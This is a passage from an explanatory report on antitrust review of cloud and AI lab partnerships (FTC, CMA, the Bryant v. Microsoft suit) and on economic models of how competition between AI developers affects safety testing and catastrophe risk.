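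The staff thought these possibilities worth watching, but they could not say whether the partnerships had harmed competition because they had not collected evidence from other developers and cloud companies. Troutman's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), a law firm's review, considered the study's significance uncertain under the new administration. Andrew Ferguson, who became FTC chairman days after the study was published, had partly dissented from it. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-OpenAI Trial Previews How Antitrust Will Steer AI's Future* notes that the FTC has not brought an enforcement action over these deals.

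### Four British reviews

The CMA can review a deal that falls well short of a takeover. The lowest level of control it can review is "material influence", the ability to affect a company's commercial policy. The higher levels are de facto control, which is the ability to determine that policy, and legal control. The deal must also be large enough. At the time of these reviews, either the target had to have UK turnover above £70 million or the deal had to give the two firms a combined 25% or more of the UK supply of some product.

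| Deal | Decision | Finding on control | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | September 2024 | Microsoft acquired a business | A merger, but cleared |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Left open | Too small in the UK to review |
| Alphabet and Anthropic | November 2024 | No material influence | Not a merger |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Material influence since 2019, no increase to de facto control | Not a new merger |

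Inflection was a start-up with a chatbot called Pi. In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost all of Inflection's staff, including two founders, and paid for a non-exclusive licence to its technology. Microsoft argued that it had not acquired a business, because Inflection still existed and owned Pi. The CMA disagreed in *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024). It reasoned that AI products quickly become obsolete without the people who improve them, so a team and its know-how can be a business even without other assets.

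The CMA had to define markets in this case, and it considered two worldwide markets, one for consumer chatbots and one for foundation models. It separated them because most consumers cannot turn a model into a chatbot, which requires fine-tuning the model, adding safeguards and refining it using people's evaluations. Safety work was therefore part of the difference between the two products. The CMA also treated chatbots built for a company's particular needs as distinct from consumer ones. It did not settle any of these boundaries, because the deal raised no concern under any plausible definition.

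The CMA counted ChatGPT as Microsoft's product to establish that it could review Microsoft's deal with Inflection. On that basis, the two companies together had 60–70% of UK visits to chatbot websites in February 2024, of which Inflection contributed at most 5 percentage points. Inflection's turnover was too low to qualify, so the review depended on this calculation, and probably on including ChatGPT in it. The CMA then cleared the deal because Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had few users and competitors did not regard it as much of a threat. American agencies might have started by presuming that the deal harmed competition, because at a combined share of 65%, even 1 percentage point from Inflection adds 2 × 64 × 1 = 128 points to the HHI.

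Amazon's and Alphabet's investments in Anthropic avoided a full review by the CMA for different reasons. Amazon had the right to be consulted on significant business issues and to hear first about a possible change of control so that it could make a counteroffer, according to the CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision*. Such consultation rights could in principle contribute to material influence, according to Competition Intelligence (2024), a blog that summarised the decision. The CMA did not have to decide whether they did, because Anthropic was too small in the UK for the deal to qualify for review. It found that Alphabet had no material influence over Anthropic, mainly because Anthropic's compute and distribution agreements with Google were not exclusive, as the law firm Weil explains.

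The OpenAI review began in December 2023, weeks after the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within days. The CMA examined whether Microsoft had moved from influencing OpenAI to controlling it. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) concludes that Microsoft had a "high level of material influence" through its money, its supply of compute and its licence to OpenAI's technology, but could not dictate what OpenAI did. OpenAI had found other investors and made a deal with Apple. In January 2025, while the review was under way, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's compute in exchange for a right of first refusal over new capacity. It kept its exclusive rights over the service through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models.

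In September 2024, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority counted Microsoft and OpenAI as one company when measuring market share. Six months later, it decided that their partnership was not a merger it could review. The decisions are consistent, because material influence is enough to combine two firms' market shares, but a review requires a recent increase in control. Microsoft had gained its influence in 2019, when OpenAI sold nothing in the UK, and the four-month deadline for challenging that step had long passed. An authority that waits until a lab is commercially important may therefore be too late to review the investment that gave the cloud company its influence.

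### Newer deals

The European Commission also regarded the Inflection deal as a merger, but dropped the case in September 2024 after the EU's top court limited the Commission's power to accept cases referred by national authorities. Google made a similar deal, combining hiring and licensing, with the chatbot company Character.AI in 2024, and Nvidia later did the same with Groq.

OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. Its commercial arm became a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests, and the nonprofit kept control. Microsoft received a stake of about 27% and gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's compute, which made OpenAI freer to choose suppliers. But OpenAI also committed to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

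The partnerships have also begun to overlap. Jing, who worked on the FTC study, notes that Amazon has agreed to invest billions in OpenAI although it already backs Anthropic, and that Nvidia owns stakes in labs that compete for its chips. Jing also describes a $45 billion agreement under which SpaceX supplies compute to Anthropic. SpaceX owns xAI, which competes with Anthropic, so it could learn Anthropic's plans from how Anthropic uses the equipment, or slow Anthropic down by limiting capacity. SpaceX might also compete less aggressively to protect its income from the agreement. Jing reports no evidence that Nvidia has favoured the labs it owns shares in, and presents the SpaceX concerns as risks.

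### ChatGPT subscribers against Microsoft

Eleven current and former ChatGPT subscribers sued Microsoft in California on October 13, 2025 (*Bryant v. Microsoft*). The *Class Action Complaint* (2025), filed by their lawyers, Bathaee Dunne, defines a "Consumer Generative AI Market" that began when OpenAI introduced paid ChatGPT subscriptions in 2023. The market includes Microsoft's Copilot and, from early 2025, DeepSeek.

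The complaint treats Microsoft as a competitor that controlled the compute OpenAI needed. OpenAI had to use Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft allegedly withheld compute while it prepared its own products. The plaintiffs say this made ChatGPT slower and less capable than it would have been, and that its subscribers overpaid. In June 2025 Microsoft let OpenAI buy compute from Google, and OpenAI's token prices fell by 80%, which the plaintiffs call a natural experiment. They want damages, and an injunction because Microsoft could restrict supply again.

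The price evidence does not fit the market very well. Software developers buy tokens, while the plaintiffs bought subscriptions, and the CMA put models sold to businesses in a different market from consumer chatbots. According to the complaint, one plaintiff paid $20 a month until she cancelled in 2024, and others were paying about $20 in October 2025, months after the supposed restraint had eased. The harm to subscribers would therefore have to be mostly in quality, which is harder to measure. Token prices were also falling across the industry, so the plaintiffs have to show how much of the 80% came from the Google deal.

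Microsoft also might not gain from weakening a company whose revenue it shared. Suppose it earned $4 a month from each ChatGPT subscription and $10 from each Copilot subscription. Driving customers away from ChatGPT would be profitable only if more than 40% of them moved to Copilot, unless Microsoft could profitably rent the unused chips to someone else. Chips were scarce everywhere, so OpenAI's shortages may have had an innocent cause. The plaintiffs still have some support from the CMA, which found that control of compute allowed Microsoft to put significant pressure on OpenAI, and that Microsoft's conduct had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models.

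Microsoft asked the court in December 2025 to dismiss the case or send it to arbitration. It called the claims devoid of fact and economic sense, according to Law360's *Bryant et al v. Microsoft Corporation*. The plaintiffs filed their opposition in January 2026, the latest step Law360 lists. Elon Musk is trying to bring a broader challenge to the same partnership. *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* (Swift and Wilts, 2026) reports that a July order could lead to a hearing of his antitrust claims, though the judge has been sceptical of them.

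### An efficient division of labour?

In *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (2026), Barnett, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argues that regulators are looking for offences before anyone has committed them. Barnett sees the partnerships as a sensible way to combine cloud companies' money and computing capacity with the skills of labs' researchers. A lab that can get money and computing capacity from a partner does not need to build data centres before it enters the market, so partnerships can add competitors. Most labs also deal with several cloud companies, which makes it difficult for any one of them to shut out the others.

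Barnett is especially critical of the theory that a company can use its power in one market, such as cloud services, to take over another. He notes that antitrust scholars generally accept this theory only in particular circumstances, and otherwise regard selling products together as harmless or useful.

This account fits Anthropic well, and the CMA reasoned similarly when it relied on Anthropic's non-exclusive contracts with Google. It fits Barnett's main example, Microsoft and OpenAI, less well, because that partnership was exclusive for years. Barnett could reply that the exclusivity weakened without any order from a regulator, but the CMA was reviewing the partnership at the time, and Microsoft may have loosened its terms partly to end the review.

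Barnett's case also depends on which harm an authority is looking for. Non-exclusive partnerships reduce the risk Barnett discusses most, because a lab with several investors is less likely to be cut off from compute or to close its models to other clouds. But they can increase the risk that worries Jing, because if every large cloud company owns part of every large lab, each company gains something when a competitor succeeds and has less reason to take that competitor's customers.

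### What partnerships may do to safety spending

Neither the FTC staff nor the CMA investigated how the partnerships affected spending on safety. The effects below are inferences from the contracts and events the two agencies describe.

An investor's money can give a lab time to test a model before releasing it, but a commitment to buy the investor's compute uses up some of that money. Suppose that a lab owes its partner $100 million a month for compute and expects a new model to earn $200 million a month. If the lab tests the model for three more months, it gives up $600 million in revenue. It also needs $300 million in cash for compute, which it would owe whether or not it waited. A lab with $2 billion in the bank can afford this, but one with $250 million would have to release the model or raise more money, even if it thought the testing was worthwhile.

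A commitment to buy compute could also make safety testing cheap. If a lab has already paid for more capacity than it needs, it can run another test on the spare machines at almost no extra cost. When chips are scarce, the same test takes capacity from training or from paying customers. The shortages described in the FTC and CMA documents suggest that labs have more often been short of capacity than had it to spare.

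The investor's own preference depends on how it earns its return. A share of revenue starts to pay when the model goes on sale, so the investor has a reason to press for an early release. Equity gives the investor more reason to worry about a scandal that would damage the lab's long-term value. Neither arrangement makes the investor pay for harm to outsiders. The old cap on Microsoft's profits may have discouraged risk a little, since Microsoft would have gained nothing from a gamble that raised its return from $92 billion to $200 billion. OpenAI abolished the cap in the 2025 reorganisation. Labs that turn to the stock market instead may not find more patient investors, because public markets also bring profit-driven pressure, as Bloomberg Government points out.

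OpenAI told the CMA that it alone decided how to divide its resources between research, safety work and commercial products. That may well be true, but Microsoft's control over compute affected how much OpenAI had to divide. OpenAI's claim also deserves some caution, because the company initially denied that Microsoft had even material influence over it, and Microsoft later acknowledged that it had such influence.

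A board's formal power to delay a model can also be weaker in practice. In November 2023 the OpenAI nonprofit's directors had the authority to dismiss Altman, and they gave Microsoft less than an hour's notice. Microsoft then hired him and offered jobs to the rest of the staff, most of whom had threatened to leave. The CMA found that Microsoft influenced his return but did not drive events, and that he might not have come back without its support. The dispute was not about Microsoft, and the CMA did not link it to a particular release. But directors who wanted to hold back a model could face the same threat if a partner had the money, chips and licence to continue the work. In an interview that month, cited by FTC staff, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said his company had the rights, staff, computing power and data to continue if OpenAI disappeared.

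A licence can also let a partner offer a model to the public before the lab launches it. Microsoft's new Bing ran on GPT-4 for about five weeks before OpenAI released the model under its own name in March 2023. OpenAI kept more control over the most advanced systems. At the time of the CMA's review, its licence to Microsoft excluded technology related to artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most work as well as people.

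The contract term that kept a lab from releasing a model on its own service first could help or hurt safety. If the partner's cloud isn't ready, the lab has to wait and may use the time for testing. But a cautious lab might prefer to start with a small release on its own service, where it can watch for misuse and withdraw the model quickly, and a strict version of the term would prevent that. The FTC staff do not say whether the term covered limited trials.

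Governance terms can also protect a lab's ability to delay a release for safety reasons. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI's 2025 reorganisation to proceed, they secured a commitment that a safety committee of the nonprofit could halt a model's release. The company's directors must also disregard shareholders' financial interests when deciding safety and security questions. On paper, these protections are stronger than any in the contracts that the FTC staff described. A supplier with leverage could still make them harder to use, so OpenAI's freedom to buy compute elsewhere may help the committee as well as the company's business.

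The investors' access to technical information probably discourages caution. If a cloud company learns a lab's methods, or trains its own model on the lab's outputs, it can catch up sooner, which leaves the lab less time to test its next model before a competitor releases something similar. Shared ownership has the opposite effect, though it may be small. If a cloud company owns 14% of a lab and a delay to its own model shifts $100 million of profit to that lab, $14 million of it belongs to the cloud company. An authority that made the company sell its stake would remove this partial compensation for delay, while one that restricted the flow of technical information would give the lab more time to test.

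## What models of an AI race predict

*Racing to the precipice* (2016), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, presents an early formal model of the race to the bottom. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and each chooses how many precautions to take. Precautions reduce both the risk of a disaster and the team's chance of finishing first. The race ends when one team succeeds, so only that team's precautions matter. Teams that care enough about winning take too few, even though a disaster would hurt them as well. The paper focuses mainly on information, and finds that teams may take more risks when they know more about one another's progress. The model has no customers, prices or market shares, which limits its use in antitrust. Economists have since built models closer to the questions courts ask, but their results differ on whether adding rivals makes a race more dangerous.

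### Splitting a fixed pool of resources

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of building AGI first. Spending on safety lowers the risk that AGI causes a catastrophe, but delays its arrival. When more firms share the same total resources, they put more of the total into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

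A sole developer that moves faster gains only earlier AGI. A developer with rivals also raises its own chance of winning by lowering theirs. Each firm therefore has a reason to spend money on this advantage, even though the industry as a whole gains nothing from it. Splitting one developer into several can also waste safety work. If a lab with 400 safety researchers becomes four labs with 100 each, and the four don't share their findings, the lab that finishes first will have had the help of only 100.

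There is also a critical number of firms below which each expects to gain from achieving AGI, even after allowing for the risk of catastrophe. With more firms than that, each expects to lose, yet they all keep racing. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit the firms whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

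Suppose safe AGI is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the loser, a catastrophe is worth −200 to every firm, and the chance of catastrophe is 40% whoever wins. A firm's expected payoff is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20 if it wins and −0.4 × 200 = −80 if a rival wins. The firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but if somebody is going to, it is 60 better off winning.

The firm would still be 60 better off if a catastrophe cost 2,000 instead of 200, because it bears that cost in both cases. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly finds that the cost of a shared catastrophe cancels out of each player's decision about when to deploy, so a worse catastrophe does not deter anyone. In the example, the cost cancels out only if the chance of catastrophe is the same whoever wins. A firm that can make its own AGI safer has a reason to spend on safety, and that reason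 grows with the cost of a catastrophe.

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also lowers the risk of catastrophe when there are fewer firms than the critical number, but raises it when there are more. Impatience probably explains the reversal. A firm that expects to gain from the race wants the result soon. With more resources the result comes soon anyway, so the firm can put more into safety. A firm that expects to lose wants to delay the result, so it spends less on speed. When all its rivals have more resources too, it can't delay the result for long, so it has less reason to limit that spending.

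In Jensen and colleagues' model of compute prices, the effect of cheaper compute depends on how much harder safety becomes as models improve. In Dziuda's model, it depends on the number of developers, so the same compute subsidy might help in an industry with two labs and do harm in one with ten. Dziuda suggests that governments might limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. That policy would be awkward for an antitrust authority, which normally tries to preserve competitors and would have to know roughly how many labs an industry can have before subsidies do harm.

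### Release now or test first

Choi and colleagues study the later decision of when to release a technology that already works. Their model has two periods, and its unit of money is the profit a sole seller earns from a safe technology in one period.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *λ* | Chance that the technology is unsafe | 0.22 |
| *L* | The firm's liability if it releases an unsafe technology | 4 |
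| *β* | Chance that a test detects an unsafe technology | 1 |
| *δ* | Weight on the second period relative to the first | 1 |
| *ρ* | Correlation between the two firms' risks, from 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
| *k* | Share the first mover keeps after a rival enters | Varies |

A firm can release in the first period and find out for certain whether the technology is safe. If it is unsafe, a catastrophe follows, and the firm pays *L* and withdraws the product. The firm can instead test in the first period and release in the second unless the test finds a problem. The test never flags a safe technology as unsafe. The assumption that a firm can withdraw its product fits a hosted chatbot better than an open-weight model, which nobody can recall once people have downloaded it.

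A firm without rivals compares two payoffs:

release at once: (1 + *δ*)(1 − *λ*) − *λL*

test first: *δ*[(1 − *λ*) − (1 − *β*)*λL*]

If the test is accurate enough, with *β* above *δ*/(1 + *δ*), the firm releases at once when *λ* is below 1/(1 + [1 − *δ*(1 − *β*)]*L*). At higher risks, up to 1/(1 + (1 − *β*)*L*), it tests first, and above that it never releases. With a less accurate test, the firm doesn't test, and it releases at once if *λ* is below (1 + *δ*)/(1 + *δ* + *L*) and never releases otherwise.

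In the example, the firm releases at once only if the risk, *λ*, is below 1/(1 + 4) = 0.20. The risk is 0.22, so the firm waits, which is worth 0.78, compared with 0.68 for releasing at once. However, even a monopolist may not wait. If the test caught only 80% of unsafe technologies, waiting would be worth about 0.60, and the same firm would release at once. Spending on better tests can therefore lead a firm to delay a release, as well as help it find faults.

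The monopolist's choice also depends on liability. Suppose consumers gain *C* for each unit of profit, and a catastrophe costs society *D*, including what the firm pays. The firm's incentives match society's when

*L* = *D*/(1 + *C*).

If *D* is 12 and *C* is 2, the right liability is 4, a third of the harm. Full liability of 12 would make the firm too cautious, because it would pay for all the harm but receive only a third of the benefit. With a perfect test, the firm would hold back any technology with more than a 7.7% chance of being unsafe, although immediate release would be better for society as long as that chance was below 20%.

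### Adding a second firm

The model then adds a rival with the same choice. If both firms release in the same period, they split the market, and each earns half the profit or bears half the liability. If one releases first and its technology proves safe, it keeps a share *k* of the market after the other enters. The firms' risks are correlated, with coefficient *ρ*, because developers build their systems in similar ways. The chance that both technologies are safe is (1 − *λ*)² + *ρλ*(1 − *λ*), or 0.694 in the example.

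If the rival waits, a firm that jumps first changes its expected profit by

−0.10 + 0.694(*k* − 0.5).

A firm that releases first loses 0.10 because its technology is untested. It gets a larger share in the second period, but the share matters only if both technologies are safe and the two firms go on to compete. Releasing first is worthwhile once *k* exceeds about 0.64. If the rival also releases early, the two split the loss, so the firm's payoff changes by −0.05 + 0.694(*k* − 0.5), which is positive once *k* exceeds about 0.57.

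The table gives one firm's expected profit at three values of *k*.

| First mover keeps | Both wait | It releases alone | Only its rival releases | Both release | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.433 | 0.472 | 0.294 | 0.383 | Both release early |
| 60% | 0.433 | 0.402 | 0.363 | 0.383 | Either both wait or both release early |
| 55% | 0.433 | 0.368 | 0.398 | 0.383 | Both wait |

Whatever the value of *k*, the firms would earn more if both waited than if both released early. At 70%, each releases early whatever it expects the other to do. At 60%, each releases early only if it expects the other to, so a rumour of a rival's launch could start the race. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by fear of missing out. The race is also much worse for outsiders. If both firms release untested technologies, there is a 31% chance that at least one is unsafe. If both wait, the perfect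 test catches every unsafe one.

More similar technologies make the race more likely, though not by much here. Jumping first would benefit a firm when *k* is above 0.63 if the two firms' risks were identical, and when *k* is above 0.66 if they were independent. Similarity increases the chance that both products survive to compete, which is when an early lead is useful.

The opposite problem, which Choi and colleagues call insufficient entry, can arise when tests are imperfect and a firm can learn a lot about its own risk from the other's release. Suppose the firms' risks are identical, *λ* is 0.26, the test catches 80% of unsafe technologies and *k* is 0.55. A firm that releases first earns 0.107, while the one that watches earns 0.333. Their combined 0.440 is more than the 0.366 they would earn if both tested first. But neither wants to release first, because each would earn 0.183 if both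 tested.

They then vary the other parameters, holding *L* and *δ* at 1. If the first mover keeps 70%, a race to the bottom can occur when the chance of an unsafe technology is between 50% and 58%, and insufficient entry can occur between 58% and 73%. Above 73%, there is no distortion, because neither firm would release early even if the two decided jointly. Below 50%, both release at once, which also maximizes their joint profit. These percentages are high because liability is only one period's profit. With *L* at 4, the race in the earlier example occurs at a 22% risk. Whether a distortion occurs within each range depends on how accurate the test is and how similar the technologies are, and fear of missing out can extend the race beyond these ranges.

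"Insufficient" here means less than would maximize the firms' joint profit. If a catastrophe would do enough harm and the two periods count about equally, society is better off when neither firm releases early. In that case, firms that delay release in the hope of learning from each other would benefit everyone else.

### Which remedies weaken the race

Antitrust remedies can change *k*. If customers can take their chat history and settings to another assistant, or if competitors get access to the leader's user data, a firm that arrives second can win more of the market. Bans on exclusive distribution should have a similar effect, because a contract that makes one chatbot the default can turn a short lead into a lasting one. The order that stops Google from signing exclusive contracts for its Gemini app could therefore reduce the reward for an early release, although the judge imposed it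 for other reasons. Such remedies do less to limit the advantage a lab gains by using its best internal model to build the next one.

The effect of an order depends on how far it lowers *k*. In the example, lowering *k* from 70% to 60% makes a race no longer certain but still possible, since each firm may rush because it expects the other to. Lowering *k* to 55% rules out a race. If *k* started at 80%, a small improvement in switching might have no effect.

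Breaking up a developer or blocking a merger changes the number of racers rather than directly lowering *k*, and a race in this model requires at least two firms. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that each additional division of a fixed pool increases the risk. Two remedies that promote competition can therefore have opposite effects on safety, because one reduces the penalty for arriving late while the other adds a competitor.

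Choi and colleagues recommend public support for open-weight models, to give customers alternatives to the leader, and wider access to compute and data for academic researchers, to encourage different approaches. These aims conflict somewhat, because many developers might adapt the same few open models and share their faults. In the example, the conflict is minor. Making the two firms' risks identical lowers the cutoff for jumping first by less than two percentage points, which a remedy that takes five points off *k* would more than offset.

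Choi and colleagues note that *k* can also include a premium for a product that has proved safe in use. A remedy that made it easier for customers to switch would not affect that premium, but one that forced distributors to treat an untried model the same as an established one might reduce it. Choi and colleagues also doubt that policymakers can change *k* or *ρ* enough, and suggest that direct regulation of risky releases may be necessary.

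### Two rivals or many

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) found that the danger comes from having at least two rivals, and that adding more makes them less reckless. Polborn's paper with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda, a year later, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the number of rivals.

Each firm in that model chooses how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger but may push it past an unknown threshold, and if any firm crosses the threshold, there is a catastrophe for everyone. Otherwise, firms with stronger technologies are more likely to win. An exponent *a* determines how decisive strength is: a firm of strength *x* wins with a probability equal to *x*^*a* divided by the sum of all firms' *x*^*a*. If winning is worth *v* times what a catastrophe would cost a firm, and risk rises steadily as restrictions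 loosen, the chance of catastrophe with *N* firms is

1 / (1 + *N*²(1 + *v*/*N*) / [(*N* − 1)*av*]).

| Number of firms | Risk if strength matters moderately (*a* = 3) | Risk if strength is far more decisive (*a* = 30) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 41.7% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 39.2% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32.0% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21.1% |

Both columns assume that winning is worth a tenth as much as avoiding a catastrophe. With *a* = 3, a firm that becomes 1% stronger gains 0.75 percentage points in its chance of winning against one equal rival, but only 0.27 points against nine. The harm from being wiped out barely changes, so each firm takes less risk when it has more rivals. The columns show the safest outcomes in which no firm would want to change its choice alone. Another such outcome is always that every firm takes the maximum risk, and it is the only one if strength is decisive enough. The benefit of having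 more firms also requires that no firm value winning more than avoiding a catastrophe.

The two papers disagree mainly because they make different assumptions. In Polborn's model, firms do not share a budget and give up only strength by showing restraint, so a newcomer takes no resources from anyone's safety work. In the later paper, firms divide a fixed pool and race against time. Polborn also assumes that one unknown threshold applies to all firms, so ten equally reckless firms are no more dangerous than one. If the risks were independent, ten firms that each had a 2.6% chance of causing a catastrophe would create a total risk of about 23%, compared with 13% for two firms at 6.7% each. However, firms facing independent risks would probably also choose different levels of risk.

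The better model for antitrust depends on the case. Merging labs usually combine their chips and staff, and a break-up divides them. The fixed pool describes both reasonably well, which suggests that a merger could reduce risk and a break-up could increase it. A new developer with its own investors does not divide an existing pool, so Polborn's model fits its entry better, as long as the newcomer is no more reckless than the others. The firm most eager to win determines the level of risk that all of them choose. If a third firm with *v* = 0.2 joins two firms with *v* = 0.1 and *a* = 3, the risk rises from 6.7% to 11.1%, although a third firm like the first two would have lowered it.

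### When rivals slow down on their own

The models so far allow each firm one choice, or a choice between two dates, but real labs can watch one another and respond. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask whether two profit-seeking labs could hold back without a government forcing them to, a question raised by that year's calls to slow development.

In the model, safety improves at a fixed speed *g*, measured as a fraction of the labs' maximum speed. If the more capable lab gets ahead of safety, both labs risk a disaster that would end their profits. A lab's profits grow at rate *a* when it develops at full speed and shrink at rate *b* when its rival does. Racing means always developing at full speed. Pacing means, roughly, that labs with equal capabilities advance only as fast as safety does, and pause if they are a little ahead of it.

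The result depends on the rate at which disasters occur once labs race past the safety line:

- If the rate is below (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*), the labs race. Permanent pacing cannot last because either lab would gain by racing.
- Between that level and (1 − *g*)*a*, both racing and pacing can last, depending on what each lab expects of the other.
- Above (1 − *g*)*a*, pacing can last but constant racing cannot.

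Suppose full-speed development raises a lab's profits by 20% a year, a rival's full-speed development lowers them by 10%, and safety advances at half the maximum speed. The labs race if the risk of disaster is under 5% a year. Between 5% and 10%, they may or may not race. Above 10%, they don't race constantly, because a leading lab would rather slow down for a while even if its rival keeps going.

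So a greater danger can restrain these labs, whereas it had no effect in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. The difference is that a leading lab can lower the shared risk by pausing, at least until its rival catches up. Faster progress in safety also encourages labs to keep to the safe speed, because they give up less growth by doing so. Governments therefore have a reason to fund safety research even if labs would not spend more on it themselves, and competition authorities have a reason to let labs share it.

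Secrecy makes pacing harder because a lab that hides a better model until release can gain a lead before its rival responds. With the numbers above, a discount rate of 15% and a disaster risk of 5.5% a year, Fudenberg and Koh's formula implies that pacing fails if models stay hidden for more than about a year. At a risk of 7%, pacing still works with a delay of up to about 4.7 years. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that information could make a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model chose their precautions only once and could not punish a rival for taking fewer.

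Pacing in this model requires no agreement. Each lab slows down because it expects its rival to race otherwise, and section 1 of the Sherman Act doesn't cover restraint that each firm chooses without an agreement. But pacing works best when labs know what their rivals have built, and an arrangement to exchange that information would raise competition law questions. The model also has only two labs. With five, each would have to watch four others, and one lab that ignored the risk could undo the restraint of the rest.

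### Putting numbers on the race

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much faster labs would move in a race than under a common rule. His model covers the period from when AI can automate the engineering work of building AI to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its compute to use for making models more capable. A fixed 5% goes to safety, and the rest serves customers. A lab that reaches the end of the period earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize.

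Gan measures danger by cumulative hazard, which is the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over the whole period. A lab in the race accepts a month's delay only if the delay reduces the cumulative hazard by at least

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*s*,

where *N* is the number of labs, *r* the monthly discount rate, *κ* the value of a month's head start in the contest, and *s* the share of the labs' total future value that goes into the prize. With three labs, this comes to about 0.083. When the chance of catastrophe is 75%, a reduction of that size lowers it by about 2 percentage points. A common rule that maximised the labs' joint profits would accept the delay for a reduction of only 0.0025. Most of the difference comes from the contest, and the rest arises because each lab counts only its own third of the danger it adds.

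| Case | Compute used for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs race, with *κ* halved | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Three labs follow a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Halving the value of a head start reduces the risk slightly more than removing one of the three labs. With that value halved, a lab a year ahead of two level rivals would win the prize 44% of the time, down from 55%. This supports the conclusion from Choi and colleagues' model that an authority worried about safety should give at least as much attention to the reward for arriving early as to the number of firms.

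Gan keeps each lab's compute the same when he adds rivals and assumes that the total danger at a given research share doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each additional lab instead adds its own danger, competitive pressure peaks at three labs and then weakens, much as Polborn found. Total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated, because the number of dangerous projects grows.

Forcing labs to devote more compute to safety has a limited effect. If every lab had to raise its safety share from 5% to 25%, the three labs would increase their capability research from 50% to 75% of compute, leaving none for customers, and the risk would fall from 75% to about 54%. One lab's restraint also has a limited effect. If it slowed to the pace of the common rule, its rivals would cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the risk would fall to 57%. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also expect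 rivals to slow down when one firm credibly commits to caution, but judging by Gan's figures, they would make up only part of the difference.

In Gan's model, if all labs publish their capability findings at once, none can get ahead, so they slow to the coordinated pace. Publishing everything this way is an extreme version of a data-sharing remedy. Gan defines catastrophe as a loss of control over AI, so the calculation leaves out the danger that someone uses published findings to cause harm. It also leaves out foreign labs, which could read the findings without publishing their own.

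The calibration is too weak to support such exact percentages. The 18 months and the 75% risk come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing labs put half their compute into research, and he chooses *κ* to produce that share. He therefore calculates how strong the contest would have to be for labs to race that hard, but doesn't show that they do. If the risk at full speed were 25%, the common rule would lower it by only 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the main case. If the risk were below about 12%, no value of *κ* would make labs put half their compute into research. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10%, though these are for AI in general rather than this rapid period.

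Gan distinguishes a common limit on research speed from an agreement on prices or output. Under the limit, labs would shift compute from research to serving customers, but customers would wait longer for better AI models. The race model has no prices or demand, so it can't show whether customers would gain overall. Gan argues that the distinction may justify treating the two kinds of agreement differently, but acknowledges that it doesn't prove an antitrust exemption would be harmless. A common limit would also need monitoring, because a lab could improve its chance of winning by secretly breaking it.

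### From a court order to the models

None of these models includes customers who choose a developer because it is careful. In Choi and colleagues' example, when the first mover keeps 70% of the market, a firm gains only 0.039 by moving before a rival that waits. That gain would disappear if customers paid 5% less for an untested technology in the first period. Each firm might still rush if it expected the other to, and preventing that would take a discount of about 23%. But customers will demand a discount only for risks they notice and care about, which excludes much of the harm to outsiders. Choi and colleagues also leave out how much to invest in safety, since their firms can delay and test but can't pay for a better test.

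Foreign rivals would weaken some remedies. Suppose an American court lets two labs merge. If the merger leaves four labs instead of five, counting those abroad, the risk in Gan's main calculation stays at 81%, because the labs race as fast as they can in either case. A merger that left two labs instead of three would lower the risk by 22 percentage points. An order may also change *k* only for domestic companies if foreign ones don't have to share data or let customers leave easily.

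The number of sellers in a court's relevant market can differ from the number of labs in the race. An open-weight developer a few months behind the frontier may keep prices down and belong in the market, but have no realistic chance of reaching the next level of capability first. A well-funded lab with nothing on sale would have no market share but could still be a full participant in the race. None of these models uses the HHI, so an authority that wanted to apply them would have to count the labs capable of winning separately from the sellers that customers can choose between.

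The first mover's share is even harder to estimate, because nobody has measured how much a portability or data-sharing order would lower it for AI models. Market data suggest that it differs between products. ChatGPT has led among consumers for years, while several developers have led at different times on a gateway used by businesses. If that pattern reflects how easily customers switch, an early release brings a more lasting reward in consumer chatbots than in models sold by the token. A remedy that made it easier to switch chatbots could then weaken the race more than a similar remedy for models sold by the token. Its effect on a lab's release dates would still depend on how much of the lab's income comes from consumers, since most large labs sell the same models to both groups.

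## When customers and liability make safety pay

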